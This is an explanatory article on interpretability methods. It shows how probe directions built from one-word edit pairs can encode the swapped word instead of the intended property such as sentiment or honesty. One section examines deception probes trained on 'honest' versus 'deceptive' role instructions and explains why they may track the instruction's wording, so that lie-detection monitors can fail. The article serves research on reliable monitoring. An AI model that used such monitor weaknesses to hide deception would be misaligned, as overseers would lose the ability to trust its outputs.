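# One-word edit pairs and probe directions that encode the edited word

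## One-word edit pairs and the directions made from them

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, and much interpretability research looks for human concepts in those numbers. To find a concept such as dishonesty or negative sentiment, researchers often write a one-word edit pair, which is two texts that differ in a single word. They label one text as having the property and the other as lacking it, then subtract the model's numbers for the second from its numbers for the first. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a direction that can be used to detect the property in new text. The further a text's numbers lie along the direction, the more of the property the text supposedly has. However, the direction may track the swapped word or its dictionary meaning rather than the property of the passage.

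### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first thing a model does with a token is look up a vector for it. This vector is a static embedding: "bank" gets the same one next to a river as next to a loan. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a stack of layers then revises the vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the revision as repeated addition. Each layer takes the current vector at a token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream:

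$$h_\ell(t) = e(t) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_k(t)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the static embedding of the token at position $t$, and $u_k(t)$ is what layer $k$ adds at that position. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers call its value at a chosen layer and position an activation.

Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Attention in these models moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a token can't reflect the words after it. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

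### Directions and probes

The search for a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Earlier work on word vectors found a similar structure, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list sentiment, truthfulness and honesty among the features for which studies report linear representations. They also list exceptions, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, and they argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. One-word edits cause difficulty with the definition of the feature and the dataset.

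*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probing classifier as one that maps a model's internal representations to some property of interest. A linear probe is a very simple kind that computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$ and predicts "yes" if the score is above zero. The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction, and there are two common ways to get one.

The first is to subtract averages. Take $n$ pairs, write $x_i^+$ for the member of pair $i$ that has the property and $x_i^-$ for the one that lacks it, and fix a layer and a position. Then

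$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^-) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference vector of pair $i$, and $\delta$ is the difference-in-means direction. The two sides of the equation differ only in the order of the arithmetic. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) prefer the pairwise form in *AutoLexSteer* because they can inspect each pair before averaging.

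The second way is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

$$P(\text{has the property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. The result can differ from $\delta$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case where truth lies along one direction, some unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, and the feature varies within the dataset. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature, while the difference of the means still points the right way. On small tidy datasets the choice may hardly matter. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted both to the adjectives of templated movie reviews,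 and in the first layer of the model GPT2-small the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Marks and Tegmark's argument assumes that the unrelated feature varies independently of the label, but an edited word varies with the label. If every positive example contains "delicious" and every negative one contains "disgusting", the word predicts the label perfectly, and nothing in either method reduces the word's influence on the direction.

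### What the edit removes and what it leaves

If someone looked for a dishonesty direction by comparing scam emails with court testimony, differences in topic, length, vocabulary or tone could account for the direction they found. Wang and colleagues note that, in practice, positive and negative prompts tend to differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper that popularised this way of reading concepts from activations, recommends pairing for the same reason and reports that difference vectors can work better when the members of a pair are alike in everything except the target concept.

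Editing a single word takes this as far as it will go. Call the unchanged text around the edited word the carrier sentence $c$, and the edited word $w$. The activation at a given layer and position then depends on both, and one can always split it up as

$$h(c, w) = a(c) + b(w) + g(c, w)$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the carrier, $b$ the contribution of the word, and $g$ whatever depends on the combination. Subtract one member of a pair from the other:

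$$d = \big[b(w^+) - b(w^-)\big] + \big[g(c, w^+) - g(c, w^-)\big]$$

The term $a(c)$ no longer appears, so the carrier's topic, length and style cannot explain the direction on their own. But the first bracket does not contain $c$. Averaging over a thousand different carriers with the same word pair, $w^+$ and $w^-$, reduces the effect of quirks in particular sentences but leaves that bracket unchanged.

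The word's own contribution may not fade a few tokens later. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made sets of prompts identical in every token but one and subtracted each set's average, which removes what the prompts share, much as a difference vector does. Since only that token varied, it must have caused any difference in a later activation. Every token that Merin varied caused such a difference at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in a sentence that had no bearing on the question. Minimal pairs are attractive because they control for everything but the edited word, but this also guarantees that the word causes any difference between their activations.

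In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) derive concept directions from pairs of texts that differ in exactly one underlying concept, with "king" and "queen" as a standard illustration. Few swaps of real words, however, change only one concept. "Disgusting" differs from "delicious" in sentiment, but it also refers to a specific emotion, applies readily to behaviour as well as food, is spelled differently, and tends to appear near different words.

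### A meal, read at two places

In the pair "The meal was delicious." and "The meal was disgusting.", the intended property is the sentiment of the sentence. The pair simplifies a template from Tigges and colleagues, who filled a short movie review with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative. They drew on 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, and fitted their directions to the residual stream at the adjective.

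At "The", "meal" and "was", the two activations are identical in every layer because the model has not reached the edited word yet. At the adjective, they differ even before the first layer. The difference vector there is the static embedding of "delicious" minus that of "disgusting", and it would be the same in any carrier sentence. (This assumes that each adjective is a single token. If one splits into two, every later token shifts by one position and the comparison is less exact.) Later layers add what they compute from the adjective and the text before it, and the initial difference stays in the sum unless a layer removes it.

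Both sentences have the same token at the full stop, so the difference between their activations there starts at zero and becomes non-zero only when attention brings in information from the adjective. That makes the full stop a more promising place to look for the sentiment of the whole sentence, and there is evidence that models store such information on punctuation. When Tigges and colleagues had a model classify movie reviews and removed the sentiment direction from its activations, it lost 76% of its accuracy above chance; removing the direction only at the commas accounted for 36%. Marks and Tegmark likewise read truth from the activations at the punctuation that ends a statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, with all statements ending in "China", true or false, in one cluster.

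So the position matters, but it doesn't show by itself what the direction encodes, because attention can carry either a judgement about the meal or a copy of the adjective to the full stop.

### An instruction to be honest or deceptive

The second example comes from attempts to catch models lying. *Representation Engineering* asked a chat model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and then supplied a statement as the model's reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use the words "honest" and "deceptive". Their recipe goes like this:

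1. Take a simple true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
2. Put it into two conversations. One opens with "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "a deceptive person" in that place. The reply is the same statement in both, fed to the model as though the model had produced it.
3. Run both conversations through the model (Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google) and record the residual stream at layer 20 for the tokens of the reply.
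4. Discard the last five tokens of the reply and average over the rest.
5. Repeat for the other statements, rescale each entry of the vectors to mean zero and variance one, and fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the conversation contained.

The fourth step is meant to keep the probe from using whether the finished statement is true. At "The blue whale is the...", the statement could still turn out true or false. Natarajan and colleagues want the probe to pick up the intent set by the instruction, so this is a sensible precaution.

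The pair is not strictly a one-word edit, since "an" becomes "a" when "honest" becomes "deceptive", and the article alone would be enough to recover the label. Also, if the statements are all true, no reply in the training set is a lie. In the "deceptive" examples, the model is told to deceive and then says something accurate about whales, so the labels record only which word was in the instruction. The probe may still have found something like an intent to deceive, and probes of this kind do flag deception in some quite different scenarios while failing in others, but the training data cannot show whether it found that intent or only the word in the instruction.

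### Three things a direction can encode

"The word" and "the property" are too coarse for sorting this out, because a word has both an identity and a meaning. A direction built from one-word edit pairs can encode

- (a) the identity of particular words: that this token is "delicious", or that it is one of the positive words on the training list;
- (b) the context-free meaning those words share: that the text contains a word for something pleasant, whichever word it is and whatever the sentence does with it;
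- (c) the property of the passage: that the writer thinks well of the meal.

In the instruction example, (a) is the presence of the word "honest" or "deceptive" (or of the article "an" or "a"), (b) is the topic of honesty or deceit, and (c) is the speaker's intention to mislead. Only (c) is useful for monitoring a model for lies.

We can now score a small training set by each of the three. A second word pair makes it a little harder for (a), which has to hold a list of words instead of one.

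| Training sentence | Label | (a) on the list of positive words | (b) word for something pleasant | (c) praises the food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meal was delicious. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The meal was disgusting. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The soup on Friday was superb. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup on Friday was revolting. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four columns are the same, so a probe that encodes only (a), only (b) or only (c) gets every training example right. Accuracy on these sentences can't distinguish the three, and neither can accuracy on new carriers with the same adjectives. Distinguishing them requires sentences for which the columns differ. "The meal was exquisite" separates (a) from the others if "exquisite" was not on the list. "Nobody could call the meal delicious" separates (c) from the others, because the word is pleasant but the verdict is not.

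A single direction can also reflect (a), (b) and (c) at once. A theorem from the research group EleutherAI concerns any linear predictor that does better on the labels than a constant guess under any of the usual training losses. The predictor's weight vector must have a positive inner product with the difference-in-means direction $\delta$, so the two point at least partly the same way. If a model represents (a), (b) and (c) linearly, all three give such predictors, and $\delta$ points partly towards each of them. It is therefore easy to show that $\delta$ has something to do with sentiment, but this leaves open how much of $\delta$ is sentiment. EleutherAI's post allows more generally that the concept a model really uses may merely correlate with the researcher's labels.

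Lexical residue here means the part of a difference vector, or of a direction, that reflects the edited words and not the intended property. It covers both (a) and (b). The term is not an established one, so anyone searching the literature will need others. Researchers use "lexical memorization" when a classifier learns which words go with which label, and "lexical confounds" when wording varies along with the thing under study. Belinkov discusses how probes can memorize word types, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) treats "lexical identity" as a possible confound in its probes. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) use "lexical influence" for a related failure, in which a model places a sentence closer to one with similar wording and a different meaning than to its own paraphrase.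 Most of these terms are about (a). There is no settled name for (b), where a probe generalises well to new words but still ignores what the sentence says.

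## How a swapped word stays readable in later activations

Probes for sentiment or honesty often read the activation at a token well after the edited word, such as the last token, in the hope that the activation there reflects the meaning of the whole passage. But these later activations also carry a trace of the word itself. The trace is faint in ordinary text, but subtracting one text's activation from that of its pair removes everything the two texts share, and the difference can consist largely of that trace.

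### At the word's own position

The static embedding of "delicious" stays in the residual stream at the word's own position unless a layer cancels it. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) follows the word "ashamed" through a twelve-layer model and lists, after each layer, the five vocabulary items whose static embeddings are closest to the activation. "Ashamed" comes first up to layer nine, usually followed by words like "embarrassed" and "shame". At layer ten, a marker that separates texts ranks above it, and by layer eleven none of the five is related to shame. This is only one word in one sentence, but its activation stays close to both the word and its near-synonyms for most of the network.

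An older result supports this. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) averaged the last four layers of BERT, a 2018 model from Google, and trained linear classifiers to tell which of 1,000 words an activation came from. The classifiers reached about 90% accuracy with one training example per word. They made errors on 3% of rare words and 40% of the most frequent ones, so "revolting" may be easier to identify from activations than "bad".

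Words that the model splits into several tokens are an exception. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on two Llama models to predict the current token and its neighbours from the activation at each layer. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They suggest that the model is replacing the fragments with a representation of the whole word. In "northeastern", for example, this would make the last fragment, "astern", harder to recover while preserving the word itself. The activations may therefore retain less information about the spelling of an edited word that splits into fragments, but just as much about its meaning.

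### From the word to the rest of the text

Only attention can carry the edit to another token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) proves this for prompts that differ only at certain positions, and splits the resulting difference into parts. For a single attention head, write $v_j$ for the vector it takes from position $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to it. If $s$ is the position of the edited word, the head's outputs at position $i$ in the two texts differ by

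$$\alpha_{is}^{+}(v_s^{+}-v_s^{-}) \;+\; \sum_{j\neq s}\alpha_{ij}^{+}(v_j^{+}-v_j^{-}) \;+\; \sum_{j}(\alpha_{ij}^{+}-\alpha_{ij}^{-})\,v_j^{-}$$

The first term comes directly from the edited word. The second comes from other tokens whose activations have already changed, so a token can carry information about the edit without attending to the edited word. The third covers shifts in attention towards or away from particular tokens. In the first layer, only the first and third terms can affect the full stop in "The meal was delicious.", because no token other than the edited word differs yet. In later layers of a longer text, all three terms can contribute.

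*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so the difference made by a swapped word practically never vanishes before then. A transformer's activations are a real-analytic (very smooth) function of its weights. The weight settings at which two given prompts produce exactly the same activations therefore take up no volume among all possible settings, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Randomly initialised weights fall outside this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The proof has exceptions, such as a model that gives two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding, but these require deliberate engineering.

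Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with identical activations in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, using every position in a layer, not only the last position.

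This means that no layer drops the edited word completely. It gives little indication of how much remains, and it doesn't guarantee any lexical residue in the average. If a swap pushed the activation in an unrelated direction in each carrier sentence, averaging $n$ difference vectors would shrink the result by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. Residue survives averaging only if the same swap has a similar effect in different sentences.

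It often does. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They modelled an activation as a sum of parts, each combining a word vector $f$ with a vector $r$ for the word's grammatical role. If a pair differs only in the word that fills role $s$, everything else cancels:

$$h^{+} - h^{-} \approx W\big[(f^{+} - f^{-}) \otimes r_s\big]$$

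Here $\otimes$ combines the two vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other, and $W$ is a fixed linear map. The right-hand side depends on the word's role but not on the rest of the sentence, so swapping the same two words should produce a somewhat different difference vector when they are the subject than when they are the object. At the full stop, the model accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models, and for over 90% in models that produce sentence embeddings. In one of the embedding models, the difference vectors for analogous swaps had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

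### A digit that a standard probe misses

Merin tested how well a probe can recover a swapped token from the activation at a prompt's last token. Merin took 77 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, chose a multi-digit number in each and made a family of ten copies that differed only in that number's last digit. Some questions supplied two families, one for each of two numbers, which gave 137 families. Each prompt began with four solved examples and ended with "Answer:".

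Merin trained two versions of a probe that reduces each activation to the 256 directions along which the training data vary most, then fits a logistic regression over the ten digits. The standard version uses each activation unchanged, while the minimal-pair version first subtracts the average of the activation's family. Merin tested both on question templates that were not in the training set.

The standard probe scored between 0.12 and 0.27, where guessing would score 0.10. After subtraction, accuracy averaged 0.79 in Ouro-2.6B, 0.88 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Ouro-1.4B it was 0.92 to 0.97 at every point tested. (The Ouro models run the same layers up to four times. The Qwen models are ordinary transformers.)

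The token didn't have to matter to the question. In Ouro-1.4B, Merin also inserted an unrelated sentence about a nearby park with 43 red benches, and varied either the number or the colour:

| What varies | Standard probe | Minimal-pair probe | Spread within a family, as a share of the spread between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a number needed for the answer | 0.15–0.23 | 0.92–0.97 | 5–7% |
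| Last digit of the number of benches | 0.14–0.30 | 0.96–1.00 | 3–6% |
| Colour of the benches | 0.19–0.40 | 0.99–1.00 | 4–6% |

Changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families, so the probe was not detecting a change in the answer. A probe that Merin trained on numbers the problem needed could also read the irrelevant ones at 0.78 to 0.97, so the trace takes much the same form wherever the number appears. Merin points out that copying would produce this, since an attention head that moves a token writes roughly the same vector for it in any context.

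More training data narrowed the gap between standard probes and minimal pairs but did not close it. With 45,249 training questions, the best standard probe reached 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B and 0.52 in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, while minimal pairs on the same test questions gave 0.79 and 0.86, respectively.

In a follow-up, Merin subtracted a single other copy of the question instead of the average of all ten. This is closer to common practice, since a one-word edit pair has only two members. Using one copy recovered most of the effect, with accuracy of 0.65 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 using all ten.

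### Why subtraction brings out a faint trace

Suppose, for illustration, that along some direction "delicious" adds 1 to the activation and "disgusting" subtracts 1, while the carrier sentence adds an amount that varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 10. Guessing the word from the sign of one activation would be right about 54% of the time. Within a pair, however, the carrier sentence adds the same amount to both activations, so subtracting one from the other leaves a difference of 2. Even if each activation also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference has the right sign more than 99% of the time.

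The word accounts for about 1% of the variance here, which is close to the real case. Merin estimates that the digit's signal along its own directions is at most a few percent of the variation from other sources. A difference-in-means direction uses the same subtraction. A trace that looks negligible in ordinary text can therefore be a large part of $\delta$.

Subtraction can preserve the intended property as well as the word. If the model represents that the writer liked the meal, the edit caused that too, so it remains in the difference just as the word does. But a standard probe's failure to find the word doesn't rule out lexical residue.

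Logistic regression doesn't explicitly subtract anything, but it can benefit in a similar way when the carrier sentences are alike. On bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers change, Merin's standard probe recovered both numbers at the last token with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. Many datasets of one-word edits are just as uniform, filling a single template from a list of adjectives or true statements.

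Digits are probably a mild case. When Merin replaced the digit with random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, even the standard probe identified them at 0.24 to 0.74, against 0.12 to 0.14 for digits. This is partly because the static embeddings of digits lie about half as far apart as those of random words. But random noise about the size of a word swap left a trace no larger than a digit's, so it also seems to matter that the new input is a different word and not just a different vector.

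A direction made from pairs eventually has to work on single texts, where there is no paired text to subtract and the carrier's full variation remains. In the made-up example, a direction that separates the members of a pair almost perfectly would do barely better than chance on an unpaired sentence. A direction can therefore do poorly outside the training template even if it mostly encodes the edited word.

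### The copy ceiling

If copies of the input are so widespread, a successful probe may be reading the input and not anything the model computed from it. Merin proposes comparing the probe's accuracy with a copy ceiling. To find it, one trains the same linear probe on one-hot codes of the inputs, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking which token was present. If an activation holds only separate copies of two inputs, $f(a) + g(b)$, a linear probe on it can do no better than one on the codes, because a linear probe on the codes can already assign any score to any value of $a$ or $b$. Accuracy above the ceiling therefore shows that the model has combined the inputs in some way. (This is a form of conditional probing, which measures what an activation offers beyond a baseline.)

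On bare sums in Ouro-1.4B, a probe at the last prompt token read the units digit of the sum with an accuracy of 0.71, against a ceiling of 0.10. Separate copies of the two numbers can't account for that. But when Merin ran a second study with comparison labels, accuracy was 0.46 above the ceiling for the difference $a-b$ and only 0.37 above it for the sum, although the question asked for the sum. Merin concludes that the model was mixing the two numbers in a generic way that makes many combinations readable. Accuracy well above the ceiling therefore doesn't establish that the model computed the value the probe was trained to read.

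In ordinary one-word edit pairs, the label depends only on the edited word, so a one-hot code of that word predicts the label with 100% accuracy and no activation can do better. The only way to lower this ceiling is to add texts in which the edited word alone doesn't determine the label. Merin does the equivalent with arithmetic by varying several numbers together, because when only one digit varies, every computed value is a function of that digit.

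### How word identity changes with depth

Researchers commonly expect early layers to deal with words and later ones with meaning. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, checked how well a linear probe could name a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), from the activation at the word itself. They covered 25 models. These are some of the accuracies for English:

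| Model | Start | 25% depth | Halfway | 75% depth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Li and Subramani describe an overall decline in accuracy across layers, which is steady in BERT and GPT-2. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, accuracy is low halfway through and then partly recovers, while in Llama 3 it changes little until near the end. Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip and recovery in newer models, using a different probe that maps each activation back towards the static embedding of its own token and finds the nearest match in the vocabulary. Accuracy was highest in the first layers and lowest around the middle, then rose before falling again near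 the output. Merin's subtraction probe, which reads a digit at the last token of a Qwen model, likewise dipped to 0.58–0.63 at layers 18 to 20 of 28 before recovering to about 0.90.

During the dip, the edited word is harder for a linear probe to extract, but the information is still present. In a one-word edit pair, every token before the edited word is identical in both texts, so if the word becomes readable again at its own position, the information must have stayed there throughout.

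Rizwan and colleagues measured at each layer how often similar wording outweighs shared meaning, a failure they call lexical influence. In one item, which is close to a one-word edit, the sentence "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" has a distractor with "closed" in place of "open", and a paraphrase that begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table". Models confused wording with meaning most often in the same middle layers where token identity was hardest to read, so the dip does not mark the point where meaning takes over. The errors became less common in later layers but never disappeared, even in models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning.

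These accuracies also understate how readable a word is within a typical set of pairs. Li and Subramani's probes had to choose among a large number of lexemes, and rare ones accounted for most of the errors. Telling "delicious" from "disgusting" is a much easier task. In a control experiment, they gave every word form a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. Halfway through Gemma-2-2B, the probe got about 56% of these labels right, compared with 69% for real lexemes. A linear probe can therefore learn a list of words and their labels from middle-layer activations even when the labels mean nothing.

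### Choosing a layer and a position

As the meal example suggested, the edited word's own token is the worst place to look for a property of the passage. Moving a few tokens away helps, at least for a probe that takes one text at a time. In Ouro-1.4B, Merin's standard probe read a digit perfectly at its own token, about half the time one token later in the early layers, and at chance from three tokens on. But the subtraction probe could still detect the digit at the end of the prompt. Later processing can weaken the trace without eliminating it. In Ouro-2.6B, the subtraction probe scored 0.92 after the first pass through the layers and 0.72 to 0.78 after the later ones.

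The same applies to the honesty probes of Natarajan and colleagues, which average the activations over a model's reply. Those tokens all come after the instruction to be honest or deceptive, but that is weak protection against picking up the instruction's wording, since a colour in an unrelated sentence is readable at the end of a maths problem. Averaging over the reply won't remove the trace if its tokens hold similar copies. Averaging over the whole text also includes the edited word's own activation. However, Rizwan and colleagues found that whole-text averages usually separated paraphrases from distractors better than the last token did, so a position that encodes less of the edited word doesn't necessarily encode more of the meaning.

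Li and Subramani could read lexemes from attention outputs alone with scores of only about 0.2 to 0.4 in middle layers, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. A probe on attention outputs may therefore pick up less of the word at its own position, although they didn't test whether it picks up more of the passage.

A value may also be readable at a position where the model does not use it. In another of Merin's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier identified the country from the last token's activation with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy. But through layer 20, replacing that entire activation with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer, because the model was using the country information at the city's token.

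Researchers often test a probe at several layers and positions and keep the combination that scores best on new pairs. If those pairs reuse the training words, a probe can get every pair right from the edited word alone, so this procedure favours layers and positions where that word is easy to read.

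## How many different words the pairs need

Each word pair has effects specific to its own words, and these are similar in every carrier sentence, so averaging over more sentences does little to remove them. Averaging over more word pairs removes more, because the effects specific to "delicious" and "disgusting" are largely unrelated to those specific to "superb" and "revolting". A direction needs more word pairs when these specific effects are large compared with the effect that all the pairs share.

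### Three parts of a difference vector

Suppose a researcher takes $K$ word pairs and places each one in $N$ carrier sentences of its own. The difference vector for word pair $k$ in its $n$-th sentence is

$$d_{kn} = \delta + \lambda_k + \varepsilon_{kn}$$

Here $\delta$ is the shared effect, meaning the average difference vector over all the word pairs and sentences that the researcher might have used. The word-pair effect $\lambda_k$ is how far pair $k$'s own average, over all possible sentences, departs from $\delta$. The remainder $\varepsilon_{kn}$ changes from sentence to sentence. So $\delta$ now stands for an ideal value, and the average over an actual dataset, $\bar d$, only estimates it:

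$$\bar d = \delta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\lambda_k + \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k}\sum_{n}\varepsilon_{kn}$$

To find the typical error, subtract $\delta$ and take the squared length of what is left. Multiplying out the square gives many products of different terms, such as $\lambda_1\cdot\lambda_2$. If the researcher picked the word pairs and sentences independently, these products average to zero, and only the squares remain. Write $L^2$ for the mean squared length of $\lambda$ and $E^2$ for that of $\varepsilon$. There are $K$ squares of average size $L^2/K^2$ and $KN$ squares of average size $E^2/(KN)^2$, so

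$$\text{expected } |\bar d-\delta|^2 = \frac{L^2}{K} + \frac{E^2}{KN}$$

The number of sentences appears only in the second term. With unlimited sentences the error falls to $L^2/K$ and no further.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a related result about directions made by subtracting the average of random examples from the average of examples of a concept. If the random examples are drawn independently, the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to one over their number. Sentences that reuse a word pair are not independent draws. The theorem also treats the concept examples as fixed, so adding random examples does not remove anything peculiar to the concept examples from the direction.

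Many datasets put every word pair into the same $N$ sentences. Each sentence can then shift all its difference vectors in the same way, for instance by weakening every adjective placed in it. This adds $S^2/N$ to the error, where $S^2$ is the mean squared length of the sentence effects. Adding word pairs doesn't reduce this term, so a large word list in a single template still has an error of $S^2$ from the sentence, just as one word pair in a thousand sentences still has an error from the word pair.

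For a probe direction the length of $\bar d$ doesn't matter, only where it points. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the error will usually be almost at right angles to $\delta$, so by Pythagoras the squared length of $\bar d$ is about $|\delta|^2$ plus the squared error. This gives

$$\cos^2(\bar d,\delta) \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{|\delta|^2 + L^2/K + E^2/(KN)}$$

The squared cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along $\delta$.

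### Words and classes in six models

Using the formula requires knowing how much of an activation depends on the particular word and how much on what a whole class of words has in common. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured both for grammatical classes. They used 78 words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that can be a subject or an object. Each word had to occur at least ten times in each class in a collection of 41,095 English sentences. They studied six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Three were Pythia models, trained on a large general corpus, and the other three were trained on a much smaller corpus of language available to children.

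Houghton and colleagues averaged the activations of each word in each class and split the averages into parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

The overall mean is $\mu$. The item effect $\alpha_i$ is what "walk" shares across its noun and verb uses, the class effect $\beta_c$ is what all the verbs share, and the interaction $\gamma_{ic}$ is what is particular to "walk" as a verb. To keep variation between sentences from inflating these estimates, each word's occurrences were split in half, every part was estimated once from each half, and dot products were taken between the two estimates. Noise in one half is independent of noise in the other, so it cancels on average.

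At the deepest layer, the item effect accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation in a token's activation, the class effect for 1 to 3%, and the interaction for 2 to 8%. The remaining 56 to 72% depended on the context. The item effect was about 7 to 24 times as large as the class effect, depending on the model and the pair of classes. Less than 1% of the item effect lay along the class direction, which supports treating the two as perpendicular.

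When Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction and trained a probe within each word, the probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.94 in the two largest models, and subjects from objects with 0.80 to 0.84. Guessing would give 0.50. So part of how the model represents a class differs from word to word. Averaging over many words removes this interaction along with the words' identities, and even a perfect estimate of $\delta$ would miss it.

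### From shares to a number of word pairs

One case inside those ranges has an item effect of 30, a class effect of 2 and an interaction of 5, in units where the total variance is 100. This is only an illustration, because nouns and verbs differ from honest and deceptive texts, and because Houghton and colleagues read the activation at the word itself, not at a later token.

With two equally common classes, the class effects are $\beta$ and $-\beta$, each with squared length 2. Their difference is $2\beta$, so $|\delta|^2 = 4 \times 2 = 8$. Each of the two edited words contributes its own item effect and interaction, so $L^2 = 2 \times (30 + 5) = 70$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, as we could with unlimited sentences, the formula gives the following.

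| Word pairs $K$ | Cosine between the average and $\delta$ | Typical cosine between one word pair's difference vector and the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

With one word pair, only about a tenth of the direction's squared length lies along the shared effect, however many sentences the researcher writes. Prompting a model to be an "honest" or a "deceptive" person uses one word pair ($K = 1$), whether with fifty true statements or five thousand. The 85 adjectives that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment could form 42 word pairs without repeating a word. With 42 pairs, the direction's cosine with the shared effect would be 0.91 here.

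Solving the formula for $K$ gives the number of word pairs needed for a chosen cosine $c$:

$$K \approx \frac{L^2}{|\delta|^2}\cdot\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}$$

In the example, reaching a cosine of 0.90 requires 38 word pairs, 0.95 requires 81 and 0.99 requires 431. The same calculation with the actual shares for each of the six models and both grammatical distinctions gives between 20 and 54 word pairs for a cosine of 0.90. This suggests that dozens of word pairs are needed, but a property with a weaker shared effect than these grammatical classes would need more.

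The last column of the table follows from the same approximation. It matters because researchers sometimes judge a direction by how well the individual difference vectors agree with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the vectors' mean cosine with their average for this purpose. (A steering vector is a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change its output.) Agreement is informative when the words vary, but otherwise it can be high even though the direction is poor. In the example, agreement falls from 1.00 to 0.33 as the direction improves from 0.32 to 0.96. Adding sentences until the direction stops changing is no safer, because with one word pair the direction settles on $\delta + \lambda_1$.

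Restoring $\varepsilon$ doesn't change much. Context accounts for the remaining 63 units in the example. If the two members of a pair had unrelated contexts, $E^2$ would be 126, and since they actually share a carrier sentence the true figure should be lower. Even with 126, a budget of 100 text pairs gives very different results depending on how the researcher spends it:

- one word pair in 100 sentences gives a cosine of 0.32;
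- ten word pairs in ten sentences each give 0.70;
- a hundred word pairs in one sentence each give 0.90.

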